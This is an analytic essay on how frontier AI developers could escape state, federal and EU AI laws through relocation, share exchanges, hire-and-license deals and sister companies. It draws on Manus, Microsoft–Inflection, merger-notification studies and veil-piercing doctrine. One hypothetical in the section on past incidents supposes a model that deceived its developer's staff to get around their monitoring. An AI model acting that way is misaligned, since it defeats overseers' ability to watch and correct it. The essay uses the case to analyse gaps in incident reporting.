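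Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies at the height of the 2008 crisis, which gave them access to government support. Congress worried that such firms would drop the status once they no longer needed it, so it included Section 117 in the Dodd-Frank Act, often called the "Hotel California" provision after the song about a hotel that guests can never leave. The section covers any company that was a bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets on January 1, 2010, and had received money from the government's main bank rescue programme. If such a company stops being a bank holding company, the Federal Reserve continues to supervise it, or its successor, as though the council had designated it. The company can appeal to the council, which can release it only by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair.

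Zions, a regional bank group from Utah with about $66 billion in assets, won such an appeal in September 2018. It wanted to merge its holding company into its bank, which already held nearly all of the group's business. The council found that the combined bank did not threaten the financial system, and another federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, continued to supervise it. Section 117 allowed this sensible simplification but put the burden on Zions to persuade the council before it could leave the category.

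The state AI laws do something similar for frontier developers, whose status never expires. But the status belongs to the company that trained the model. If Merrow sold its model and research division to a new company, the buyer would have trained nothing and might have no duties until it began a large training run of its own. A legislature could borrow the successor rule:

> A person that acquires a frontier model together with the business that developed it takes on the seller's status under this law until the regulator releases that person.

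The clause would not cover someone who only bought a licence to use the model. Without the release, a company that bought an obsolete model would keep the status forever.

A company can also try to benefit from an exemption, such as the one New York gives universities for academic research. If a company paid a university to train a model and then sold the model, the university would probably be exempt, and the company could argue that it had neither trained the model nor initiated the training. The state could limit the exemption to models that no company deploys commercially, which would keep ordinary research exempt.

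### Manus and the move to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, a Beijing start-up, developed it, and it became famous when it launched in March 2025. Within weeks, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. The US Treasury then asked whether new restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI applied to the deal.

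Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reports that the lawyers disputed both of the conditions required for the rule to apply. They argued that Manus was not technically Chinese, since its parent was incorporated in the Cayman Islands and its staff worked in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China. They also said it was not developing AI models, because it built its product on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, and only fine-tuned some of them.

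In the summer of 2025, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), it also dissolved the original Chinese company and set up a new holding structure in the Cayman Islands and Singapore. This went well beyond an inversion, since people and work moved too. In December 2025, Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion. Meta promised that Manus would have no continuing Chinese ownership and would stop offering its services in China (Fortune, 2025).

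China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's acquisition of Manus on January 8, 2026, covering export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment (Caixin, *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus*, 2026). The authorities barred Manus's founders from leaving the country. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal. O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls it the first completed deal that China had ordered undone under its 2021 rules on security reviews of foreign investment.

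The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It referred to the Manus "project" and named no company, which O'Melveny reads as a sign that the commission was looking past the corporate structure. According to the firm, China probably chose this power over others because export controls could have restricted the technology but could not have reversed a change of ownership, and a merger case would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published decision.

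The White House responded that it would defend American technology companies against "undue foreign interference of any sort," according to Newsday. Meta insisted that the deal had been lawful but did not challenge the order. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* suggests that Meta held back because it earns a lot from Chinese advertisers, even though China bans its services.

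In August 2026 some of Manus's earlier investors bought it back for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) names the Chinese technology company Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG among them. Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, did not take part. Manus had tried to become a non-Chinese company, but Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. By early September Manus was operating independently again under its founders, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026).

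China may have objected to Manus's sale rather than its relocation. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) notes that Manus had reportedly obtained Beijing's approval to relocate, and that the trouble began when it sold itself to an American company less than six months later. ByteDance and the online retailer Shein have also kept large operations in Singapore for years.

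China has since written broader rules. Regulations in force since July 1, 2026, let the government order investors to sell overseas holdings and ban unapproved transfers of staff abroad in sensitive sectors, according to The Financial Express' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal*. Fines can reach 10% of a deal's value, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Yang and Osawa report in *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul* that several Chinese AI companies are considering incorporating at home instead of overseas. The immediate reason was a signal from China's securities regulator that companies incorporated abroad would find it harder to list their shares, so the Manus order was probably only part of the cause.

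The American test that Benchmark's lawyers examined had defined conditions that a company could plan around. The Chinese power had none, so it was nearly impossible to avoid, but a company trying to comply also couldn't know in advance whether a sale was allowed. China could also enforce the power against people and revenue within its reach. Morgan Lewis warns that moving between countries may expose a company to both governments at once, because each can treat the other's claim as evidence that the company never really left.

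### Laws that follow the model

Suppose the shareholders of Halden, which has trained a model using 1.8 × 10^26 operations, exchange their shares for shares in a new parent company in Singapore. If Halden's engineers stay in New York and its customers stay where they are, none of the main frontier AI laws would stop applying.

The bill before the New York State Assembly covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so the parent's address is irrelevant. Moving the training run to a data centre in Singapore would not be enough to avoid the bill either. If the engineers who direct the run still work in Manhattan, Halden is probably developing the model partly in New York. Even if all its staff left the state, Halden would be deploying the model there as soon as a New York customer was given access.

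The EU AI Act likewise applies to models placed on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Before placing a model on that market, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documents and answers to the AI Office. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk. The representative gives officials someone to contact, which helps with a practical weakness of all such rules, the difficulty of enforcing them against companies abroad. For example, it is hard to collect a fine from a company in Singapore that has no assets in the EU.

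A company can escape this kind of trigger only by leaving the market, and the cost of leaving depends on the market's size. If Halden earned $250 million a year in the EU at a profit margin of 30%, leaving would cost it $75 million a year, and it would presumably comply. If it earned $20 million there at the same margin, leaving would cost $6 million, and strict duties might drive it out. Regulators of large markets can therefore use this kind of trigger more confidently than regulators of small ones. Companies do sometimes withhold products. In 2024, for example, Meta said it would not release a new model that handled images as well as text in the EU, because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable.

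A law that covered only developers incorporated in the United States would be much weaker, because Halden could escape it with the same exchange of shares that American companies used before 2004. Congress could add an ownership test like section 7874, or adopt an idea from the Biden administration's 2022 budget proposal, which Marples and Gravelle describe. That proposal would have treated a company as American if former US shareholders held more than half of it or if it was managed and controlled in the United States. The management test would suit AI developers, because moving senior researchers is harder than moving a registration, but covering models on the American market would be simpler.

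Laws that apply wherever a developer has customers also have a drawback, since a developer with customers in 30 countries could face 30 sets of duties. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies will have to trade off the risk of arbitrage, where companies choose the most lenient country, against the risk of fragmentation. Countries with similar interests may agree on common rules, though Lancieri expects their differences to make this difficult.

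### Models trained abroad and used only internally

Suppose Halden trains its next model in Singapore and never sells it. Its researchers use the model to write code and design better models.

Like California, New York requires large frontier developers to report to the state on the risks of internal use, normally every three months. A model that Halden keeps to itself needs no public transparency report, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. But these duties also depend on a link with the state. If Halden's New York staff use the model every day while it runs on servers in Singapore, the state can argue that it is "operating" partly in New York. The bill does not define the word, so Halden could answer that a model operates where its chips are. If the staff who use the model are also in Singapore, the law does not cover it.

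Selling a different model in New York would not change this. The scope clause limits the whole law to models with a connection to the state, so Halden could have full duties for the model it sells and none for a more powerful one it keeps abroad. An amendment could extend the scope from the model to the developer:

> If a large frontier developer deploys any frontier model in this state, its duties also cover every other frontier model that it or its affiliates develop or use, wherever they do so.

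Under this amendment, the territorial condition would depend on an activity, but meeting it would have company-wide consequences, because selling one model in the jurisdiction would bring the company's other models under the rules. A state that regulated conduct abroad in this way would invite a constitutional challenge, so Congress would be in a stronger legal position to do it. Requiring only a confidential summary of the foreign models' risks could also make a challenge less likely.

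California's SB 53 has no territorial clause, so its text would not exclude the model in Singapore. But a court could still limit the law's reach, and state officials would have few ways to discover an unannounced model overseas.

An EU recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, says that a provider also places a model on the market when it builds its own model into a system that it sells or puts into service there. It adds that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If Halden's private model answers difficult questions for a product sold in France, the duties probably apply. If it only helps researchers in Singapore design the next model, Halden has a good argument that they do not, even if Europeans later buy the result. The Commission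 could narrow that gap by stating when a model that helps to build a commercial product counts as essential to it.

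## Transferring staff and technology without a merger

A company can gain most of what makes another company valuable without buying it, by hiring its founders and leading engineers and paying to license its technology. The other company keeps its name, its shareholders and the rest of its staff. Large technology companies have made several such deals with AI start-ups since 2024. The best evidence about these deals comes from merger law, because US companies must notify the government before a large acquisition but not before hiring people.

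### What companies have to report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and then usually to wait 30 days before completing the deal. Congress wanted to stop companies from merging quickly and quietly, because it is hard to separate them afterwards. *Misaligned Measures of Control* (Asil, Barrios and Wollmann, 2023) gives the example of El Paso Natural Gas, which bought a likely competitor in 1957. The government won its case after seven years of litigation, and El Paso took another ten to sell the business. The Act doesn't change which mergers are legal, so the agencies can still challenge mergers that companies didn't have to report, provided they find out about them.

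The Act covers purchases of assets, of voting shares, and of control over partnerships and limited liability companies. It has two thresholds for the size of a deal, which started at $50 million and $200 million and now rise with national output. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) gives the upper threshold as $535.5 million in 2026, which implies a lower one of about $134 million. Above the upper threshold, the size of the companies doesn't matter. Between the two, the parties generally have to file only if the target has at least $10 million in assets and the buyer at least $100 million, with both figures also adjusted upwards.

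That asset test works badly for AI start-ups. Accounting rules treat research spending as an expense, so software and models that a company developed itself do not appear among its assets. Suppose a buyer pays $400 million for a start-up whose accounts show $15 million in cash and computers. The $15 million is below the adjusted minimum, now about $27 million, so the parties don't have to file. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (Kepler, McClure and Stewart, 2024) finds that thousands of acquisitions have gone unreported for this reason.

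### Three studies of unreported mergers

In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold for merger notification from about $10 million to $50 million, and notifications fell by 70%. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) uses the change to test whether notification had been discouraging mergers between competitors. Using more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011, it compares deals large enough to need a filing both before and after the change with smaller deals that needed one only before it. Within each group, it compares mergers between companies in the same industry with all other mergers.

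Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell by about 90%. Mergers within an industry rose sharply among these deals but not among the larger ones. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, estimates the increase at 324 a year. Reduced paperwork and delay can't easily explain it, because they applied to all newly exempt deals, not just those within an industry. A likelier explanation is that competitors had been avoiding mergers that the authorities would have examined.

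This is good evidence that notification deters mergers, but it shows little about avoidance, because a company that merges after Congress has exempted its deal has not arranged anything to escape the rule. *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) adds that the study's industries are far broader than the markets competition authorities use, so some of the companies counted as competitors may never have competed. Wollmann acknowledges that the data also cannot separate harmful mergers from useful ones.

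The cluster of deals at exactly $50 million in Wollmann's data is weak evidence that parties chose that price to avoid the threshold, because deals also cluster at other round numbers. The data contain 293 deals at $50 million, compared with ten or fewer in each nearby band of $100,000, but there are also 200 deals at $45 million and 142 at $55 million.

The later thresholds are not round numbers, and they change every year. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below them. Their 2021 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, which has the same title and covers deals from 2001 to 2019, reports that the cluster moved each year with the threshold. There was no cluster below the following year's threshold, or among hotel and real estate deals, which never need a filing.

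Buyers in these deals also paid lower premiums, more often agreed to later payments that depended on the business's performance, and were more likely to give the target's chief executive a job. These terms could help the parties keep the price below the threshold while still rewarding the seller. They are the strongest evidence of intent in the three studies, but the evidence applies to the deals as a group. If there are 14 deals where one would expect ten, four are probably there because of the threshold, but one cannot tell which four from the statistics.

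The third study, by Asil and colleagues, is about private equity firms, which raise money from investors to buy companies and later sell them. A firm usually buys a company through several investment vehicles. The firm's managers run all of them, but the Act defines control mainly by ownership, so it treats each vehicle as a separate buyer. In the study's example, a firm's vehicles buy a company for $200 million in January 2023, when the filing threshold was $101 million. The largest vehicle takes 45%, worth $90 million, so none of them has to file. With the same split, no vehicle would have to file until the price reached about $224 million.

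If the target is a limited liability company, the vehicles may not have to file, whatever the purchase price, because none of them acquires the half share that counts as control. A newly formed vehicle is also less likely to meet the asset test, which excludes the cash it is about to spend on the purchase and may leave it with no assets to count.

Filings are confidential, so Asil and colleagues estimated reporting rates from the authorities' published decisions to end waiting periods early. Among mergers worth about $100 million to $500 million, the rate was more than 25 percentage points lower for private equity deals. Waiting times also suggested that private equity reported less. Delays between announcement and completion began at $50 million for listed companies' deals, but at $200 million for the typical private equity deal.

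Private equity firms use several vehicles to reduce taxes, share risks and divide fees, and would probably do so even without the Act, so these results do not show that the firms meant to avoid a filing. An AI law with the same definition of control could also miss a group of developers under one management.

### The hire-and-license deals

| Deal | What the large company obtained | What remained |
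|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Almost the whole team, including two founders, and a non-exclusive licence | The company, its chatbot Pi and a new chief executive |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | The chief executive, much of the team and a non-exclusive licence | A smaller company |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Both founders, some researchers and a non-exclusive licence, reportedly for about $2.7 billion | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
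| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | A 49% stake for about $14.3 billion, and the founder as an employee | A data-labelling company under a new chief executive |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | The chief executive, some researchers and a non-exclusive licence, for about $2.4 billion | The coding product and most of the staff, which the start-up Cognition bought days later |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | The chief executive, the president, the core engineers and a non-exclusive licence, for $20 billion | An independent company running a cloud service |

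A non-exclusive licence lets the owner of a technology keep using it and license it to others. The FTC's notification office has long taken the view that such a licence is not an asset, whatever the price, and the Act does not cover hiring. Nvidia could therefore pay Groq about 37 times the upper threshold without filing. Meta bought shares in Scale AI, but the Act covers only shares with voting rights, and these reportedly had none.

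In a March 2026 letter to Nvidia, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued that the Groq licence was worth much less to anyone else once the key engineers had left, because the technology would fall behind. HSF Kramer points out that Groq stayed in business and can still license its chip designs to others. Both can be true, since a company may keep everything it owned before the deal but no longer have the engineers to improve it.

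American authorities have so far inquired into such deals more often than they have brought cases. The FTC reportedly sought information from Amazon about its Adept deal in 2024, and the Justice Department reportedly examined Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. In February 2026, Warren, Blumenthal and Senator Ron Wyden wrote to both agencies about the Groq deal and five others. The following month, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called such deals a "red flag".

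In the European Union the problem has been jurisdiction. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* describes how the European Commission encouraged member states in 2021 to refer mergers to it even when they fell below national thresholds. Several countries referred Microsoft's deal with Inflection. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in a different case that countries could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves, and the countries withdrew their requests. Some countries, including Italy, can call in small mergers. The Commission accepted Italy's referral of Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai and approved the deal in late 2024. Nvidia challenged the referral in court in 2025.

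### The British finding on Microsoft and Inflection

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal in which two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. British law defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so it need not be a company. The CMA decided in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that Microsoft had acquired an enterprise.

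Microsoft argued that it had obtained only what lawyers call bare assets, as any employer does when it recruits. Each Inflection employee had resigned and accepted a separate offer, and no offer depended on how many others accepted. Inflection still owned Pi and all its intellectual property. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new employees could use what they knew without being sued.

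The CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying equipment separately on the market, a test that comes from a UK Supreme Court case about a ferry company. Microsoft had gained a team with established projects, shared know-how and habits of working together, and the team continued Inflection's plans for consumer products at Microsoft. Inflection had also agreed, for a fee, not to sue over the hiring, and Microsoft's offers depended on that agreement. Inflection's new staff needed help from their predecessors, which Microsoft agreed to provide for a transitional period.

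The CMA concluded that a team with the relevant know-how could be an enterprise even without any other assets. AI models soon become obsolete unless someone keeps developing them, so much of a developer's value moves with its staff. Under this reasoning, not all recruitment would count as a merger. If Microsoft had hired five Inflection engineers for five unrelated projects, there would have been no continuing activity.

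The deal also had to be large enough for the CMA to review. It failed the test based on UK turnover but passed another, which requires the combined business to supply at least 25% of some product in the UK. The CMA measured visits to chatbot websites and counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because it considered that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. On that measure the combined share was 60–70%, of which Inflection contributed at most 5%. That small contribution also helps explain why the CMA then approved the deal, since Pi was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

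Even Britain's flexible definition of a merger has limits. In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023).

British companies generally don't have to notify regulators of mergers in advance, so the Inflection decision created no new duty to file. A broad definition of a merger therefore causes them fewer problems. In the United States, a company that fails to report a notifiable merger breaks the law, so it needs to know beforehand whether hiring 40 people will count as one. Frontier AI laws are closer to the American system in that developers must work out for themselves whether they are covered.

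### The rule against avoidance devices

Under the FTC's Rule 801.90, US authorities disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" a filing and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. The FTC explains that this includes devices that only delay the filing.

HSF Kramer calls enforcement sporadic and describes five cases between 1988 and 2019, all of which were settled. In three cases from 1988, investors had an investment bank buy shares for them so that neither the investor nor the bank held enough to require a filing. Donald Trump, one of the investors, paid $750,000. In 1992 the construction company Beazer paid $760,000 after buying shares in a takeover target through a partnership that no partner controlled.

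The 2019 case concerned Toshiba's sale of its medical equipment business to Canon. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended on March 31, 2016. In March, Canon paid $6.1 billion for options on nearly all the shares, while a specially created company held the voting shares for a nominal sum. Canon then filed for clearance, received it and exercised the options in December. The authorities argued that Canon had effectively owned the business since March, because it alone stood to gain or lose from changes in the business's value. Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each, together less than 0.1% of the price.

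To apply the rule, FTC staff ask whether the parties chose a structure for a benefit that came from avoiding or delaying the filing. A tax saving unrelated to the filing would not count against them. Staff have also become stricter, and the FTC has withdrawn earlier advice that a special dividend could never be an avoidance device.

Sources disagree about how far the rule goes. Wollmann's appendix treats any manipulation of a deal's price to avoid a filing as forbidden. HSF Kramer consider it lawful to set a price just below the threshold, even expressly to avoid a filing, because the buyer really has paid less than the threshold. HSF Kramer's reading fits the rule's reference to substance better, at least when the price is genuine. If part of the payment were disguised as a generous salary for the seller, the deal would in substance cost more.

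The same reference to substance makes the rule difficult to apply to Nvidia and Groq. Even if the FTC found an email showing that an executive had chosen a licence purely to avoid a filing, it would still have to establish what the parties had really done. Neither hiring people nor taking a non-exclusive licence requires a filing, so if that is what Nvidia did, disregarding the form of the deal changes nothing. The FTC would have to show that Nvidia had in substance bought Groq's assets. HSF Kramer, a law firm that advises companies on mergers, thinks past cases do not support that argument. It accepts that the rule could apply if a supposedly non-exclusive licence were exclusive in practice, for example because the start-up dissolved after granting it.

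Changing the notification rules would be more reliable. In 2013 the FTC amended them to cover certain pharmaceutical patent licences that companies had not previously had to report. It could similarly treat a technology licence as an asset when the buyer also hires most of the team that developed the technology. Companies would then know in advance which deals to report, and the FTC would not have to prove why they had structured a deal in a particular way.

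### When a team leaves a covered developer

Competition authorities worry that these deals make large companies larger. For an AI law with a revenue test, a team's move to a large company causes fewer problems than a move from a large developer to a new company. Microsoft had revenue of about $212 billion in 2023, so a frontier model that Inflection's former team trained there would belong to a large frontier developer. A small start-up that trained the same model might be in the lower tier.

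Suppose Halden has trained a model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, earns $900 million a year and spends $1.1 billion a year on frontier research, partly with investors' money. In March 2027, 150 of its 180 researchers leave to join a new company, Corvane, which shares no owners with Halden. Corvane pays for a non-exclusive licence to the model's weights and code, and budgets $1.3 billion for research that year. It earns $300 million in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028.

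| | Compute trigger (either tier in California) | Revenue test (California's upper tier) | Spending trigger of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden keeps selling the model and stops training | Covered indefinitely | Covered while its revenue stays above $500 million | Covered until the end of 2027 |
| Corvane only uses its copy | Not covered | Not covered | Covered from the start |
| Corvane fine-tunes its copy with 2 × 10^25 operations | Unclear | Not covered before 2029 | Covered from the start |
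| Corvane trains a new model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered before 2029 | Covered from the start |

Halden still owes every duty for the old model under California's SB 53 (AGORA's copy). It must follow its safety framework and report incidents, although most of the people who understood the model have left. Corvane has the same weights on its own servers but no duty to protect them, because it hasn't trained a model. Halden could require good security in the licence, but the law doesn't oblige it to. New York's change-of-ownership filing would probably not help, since a licence doesn't change ownership.

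The public might not learn of the transfer either. Licensing a new model to another company normally requires a transparency report, but SB 53 makes an exception if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The exception would probably apply if Halden had never released the model and Corvane took it for further development.

**A model built from the old one.** After Corvane's fine-tuning, the model has been trained with a total of 2 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. But Corvane used only a tenth of those, so the state would have to argue that Corvane inherits the earlier compute, as it would if two companies had split a training run. Under the EU's one-third rule, Corvane would become the modified model's provider only if it added more than 6 × 10^25 operations.

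Corvane is clearly a frontier developer once it begins training a model from scratch. It is still in the lower tier, however, because it had no revenue in 2026 and only $300 million in 2027. It reaches the upper tier in January 2029, nearly two years after the team arrived. Until then it needs no safety framework and faces none of SB 53's civil penalties, though largely the same people are doing the same work they did at Halden.

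The spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose handles this case much better. Because it also counts planned spending, a new company is not exempt just because it has no past spending. The trigger works less well for Halden, which would stop being covered at the end of 2027 while still selling a frontier model. Legislators would also need to decide whether a licence fee counts as research spending. If not, a company could pay $2 billion for a finished model, spend $100 million on improving it and stay outside the law.

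**Past incidents.** SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If Halden discovered an incident in February, it still has to report it even if its staff left in March. But suppose an engineer at Corvane rereads old notes in June and realises that the model had deceived Halden's staff to get around their monitoring, seriously enough to count as an incident. Halden hasn't discovered anything, so its 15 days may not have begun. Corvane is not yet a frontier developer, and the incident happened at another company. The engineer could report it through the state's channel for the public, but doesn't have to.

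A simple remedy would be to require a developer that licenses out a frontier model to keep its safety records, and to require the licensee to pass on anything it learns about earlier incidents. Microsoft promised to lend the employees it had hired from Inflection back to that company, which shows that companies can arrange this kind of help when they have a business reason to.

Fines for past breaches stay with the company that committed them, which may have little money left after the deal. If a start-up paid the licence fee it received to its shareholders and then closed, the state might have nobody to collect from. California's maximum fine is too small for avoiding it to motivate a deal. Much larger penalties could make avoidance worthwhile, and legislators could then require the start-up to set aside part of the fee for a few years.

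The successor clause suggested earlier, for a person that acquires a frontier model together with the business that developed it, would not clearly cover Corvane, which has bought neither. A version based on the British approach would:

> A person takes on a frontier developer's status under this law if, within any 12-month period, it obtains the weights of that developer's frontier model, by licence or otherwise, and hires most of the staff who developed it. The developer's revenue in the preceding calendar year also counts as that person's until the end of the calendar year after the hiring. The original developer keeps its duties.

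Corvane would then be in the upper tier from March 2027, and from the end of 2028 its own revenue would keep it there. The clause uses two facts that officials can check, so they would not need to prove a motive or judge whether an activity had continued. Its weak point is the word "most", because a company that hired 89 of the 180 researchers, including all the best ones, would fall outside the clause. Adding the British test of economic continuity as an alternative would cover that case but create more uncertainty for everyone else.

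The clause deliberately excludes staff who leave without the weights. Researchers often quit large AI companies to start their own, as Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI, and California has long refused to enforce most noncompete agreements. A team that takes only its experience has to train a new model before it has anything dangerous to protect. A compute trigger then covers the team, and the remaining gap is the time before its revenue is high enough to meet a revenue threshold. Legislators could close that gap for every new company, wherever its staff came from, by counting money raised from investors as well as revenue.

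## Legal rules that look through corporate structure

Each clause suggested so far, including the one for Corvane, covers only a move its drafter anticipated. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect existing law to deal with the rest, and they name four doctrines: veil piercing, substantive consolidation in bankruptcy, the integrated enterprise test in labour law and common control in banking. The first two determine who pays after something has gone wrong. An AI law with a size threshold needs rules like the last two, which determine in advance which companies a law covers.

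### Veil piercing

A creditor who wants a company's owner to pay the company's debts can ask a judge to pierce the corporate veil. California courts require proof that the owner and the company were not really separate, and that it would be unjust to hold only the company responsible. Judges look for signs such as mixed bank accounts, missing records and a company that never had enough money for its business. An unpaid debt is not enough by itself, since every creditor who asks for this has one.

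Almost no state corporation statute addresses veil piercing, according to Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991). Thompson suggests that a precise definition might invite more abuse, because lawyers would plan transactions around it. Because the doctrine is vague, neither an owner trying to escape liability nor a regulator trying to impose it can be sure of winning.

In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), one of the cases that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, New York's highest court ruled for the owner. Carlton had divided a taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance required by law. One of the cabs injured a pedestrian, who sued Carlton personally. The court held that dividing the fleet this way was not enough to make Carlton liable, and that the legislature could raise the insurance minimum if it was too low.

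A more basic limit for an AI regulator is that veil piercing only makes an owner answer for an obligation the company already has. Suppose Halden Labs and Halden Compute each do half of a training run, and a court decides that neither is a frontier developer. Then neither has broken the law, and there is no penalty to pass on to the parent.

Courts have sometimes looked through a company to protect the purpose of a statute. Federal law once made bank shareholders pay an extra sum if their bank failed. In *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944), the Supreme Court imposed that liability on the shareholders (apparently several thousand) of a holding company that owned bank shares, to prevent evasion. Thompson treats the case as special because the banking statute itself imposed the liability.

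Courts have ruled both ways on coverage. In 1971 a federal appeals court applied restrictions on telephone companies to their subsidiaries that did not run telephone networks. In 1975 Mississippi's highest court held that a law requiring an insurance applicant to disclose its shareholders did not require it to disclose its parent's shareholders. Each ruling depended on its statute, so the two offer little guidance on how a court would read an AI law that does not address the issue.

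### How often courts pierce the veil

Thompson examined 1,583 reported cases decided up to 1985 and found that courts pierced the veil in 40.18% of them. The rate was 45% in California and 35% in New York, a difference that could be due to chance. Government plaintiffs succeeded more often, in about 58% of cases, so a state attorney general may have somewhat better odds. McPherson and Raja (2010) repeated the study and found a similar rate.

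Later estimates of how often veil-piercing claims succeed vary widely. Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) used 2,908 cases from 1658 to 2006. *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the success rate in Oh's study as 48.51% overall and 50.86% in California. It also cites a study by John Matheson of cases from 1990 to 2008, which found a rate of only 31.86%. A newer project by Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, classified more than 17,000 opinions, mostly by machine. The blog post gives no overall success rate, but it confirms that a company's funding and its attention to formalities influence judges.

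People choose which disputes to take to court, so none of these percentages is the chance that a court would look through an AI developer's structure. Suppose the creditors of 100 subsidiaries want the parent companies to pay. The creditors would clearly lose 60 of these disputes, so they don't sue, and would clearly win 20, so the parents pay without going to court. Courts decide only the 20 uncertain disputes and pierce the veil in eight. A researcher counting decisions would find a success rate of 40%, although the parents paid in 28 of the 100 disputes.

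Thompson acknowledges this problem but notes that the rate barely changed over several decades, which might mean that selection did not distort the results much. A steady rate is weak evidence of that, because if courts became stricter, creditors would drop more of their weak claims, and the rate among the remaining cases could stay the same.

Reported opinions also cover only a small part of what courts do. Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, note that as few as 3% of federal trial judges' decisions come with a reasoned opinion that researchers can easily find, so they used court records to follow a sample of federal lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2005. Judges pierced the veil on the merits in only about 10% of veil-piercing motions, or 20% including cases where the defendant did not respond. But many creditors settled while the claim was still pending, and Boyd and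 Hoffman estimate that plaintiffs got some value from the claim in nearly 78% of cases.

A creditor's motion had roughly an 80% chance of success if the company had fewer than 300 employees, and less than 20% if it had more than 2,100. The estimate for large companies is rough, because more than half of the companies in the sample had ten employees or fewer. Thompson found no case of a court piercing the veil of a publicly held company, though only nine of the cases involved one.

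These figures describe the company whose veil the creditor wants to pierce. When the creditor is pursuing a parent company, that means the subsidiary. A creditor would therefore have a fairly promising case if the subsidiary were a shell with 20 employees and no money, even within a giant group, but not if it were a well-funded laboratory with 3,000 employees. Oh also found that courts were less willing to hold corporate owners liable than individual shareholders.

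*Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?* (Gevurtz, 2025) examined only successful veil-piercing claims. In about three quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken money out of the company. An AI developer that openly divides its research between two properly funded subsidiaries has done neither.

### Reaching a sister company

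Halden Labs and Halden Compute are sister companies, since neither owns the other. Epps Coulson's *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law* describes the traditional way to hold one sister company liable for the other's debts as a triangle. The creditor must first pierce the veil between the company that owes the money and its owner, then the veil between that owner and the sister company, justifying each step separately. In *Mortimer v. McCool*, a Pennsylvania court required this sequence and held that running companies together was not enough.

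California's courts are more flexible and sometimes treat sister companies as a single enterprise, without a separate argument for each step. But the creditor must still show that the companies were not really separate and that respecting the separation would be unjust. Shared offices, managers and engineers help show that the companies were not separate, but do little to show injustice. *Pertuis v. Front Roe Restaurants, Inc*, a law review comment on the decision of the same name, explains that South Carolina's highest court also requires evidence of fraud or unfairness.

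California's limits matter most after a breach. If Halden Labs owed a penalty and had no money, the state could ask a court to make Halden Compute pay. The state's case would be strong if Halden Labs had moved the money to Halden Compute after an investigation began, but weak if the two companies had only shared an office and a chief executive.

### Pooling companies in bankruptcy

Under substantive consolidation, the creditors of all the pooled companies share one fund. In *In re Owens Corning* (2005), which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, a federal appeals court held that whoever proposes consolidation must prove one of two things. Either the companies ignored their separateness before the bankruptcy so thoroughly that creditors dealt with them as one, or their affairs are now so tangled that separating them would hurt every creditor.

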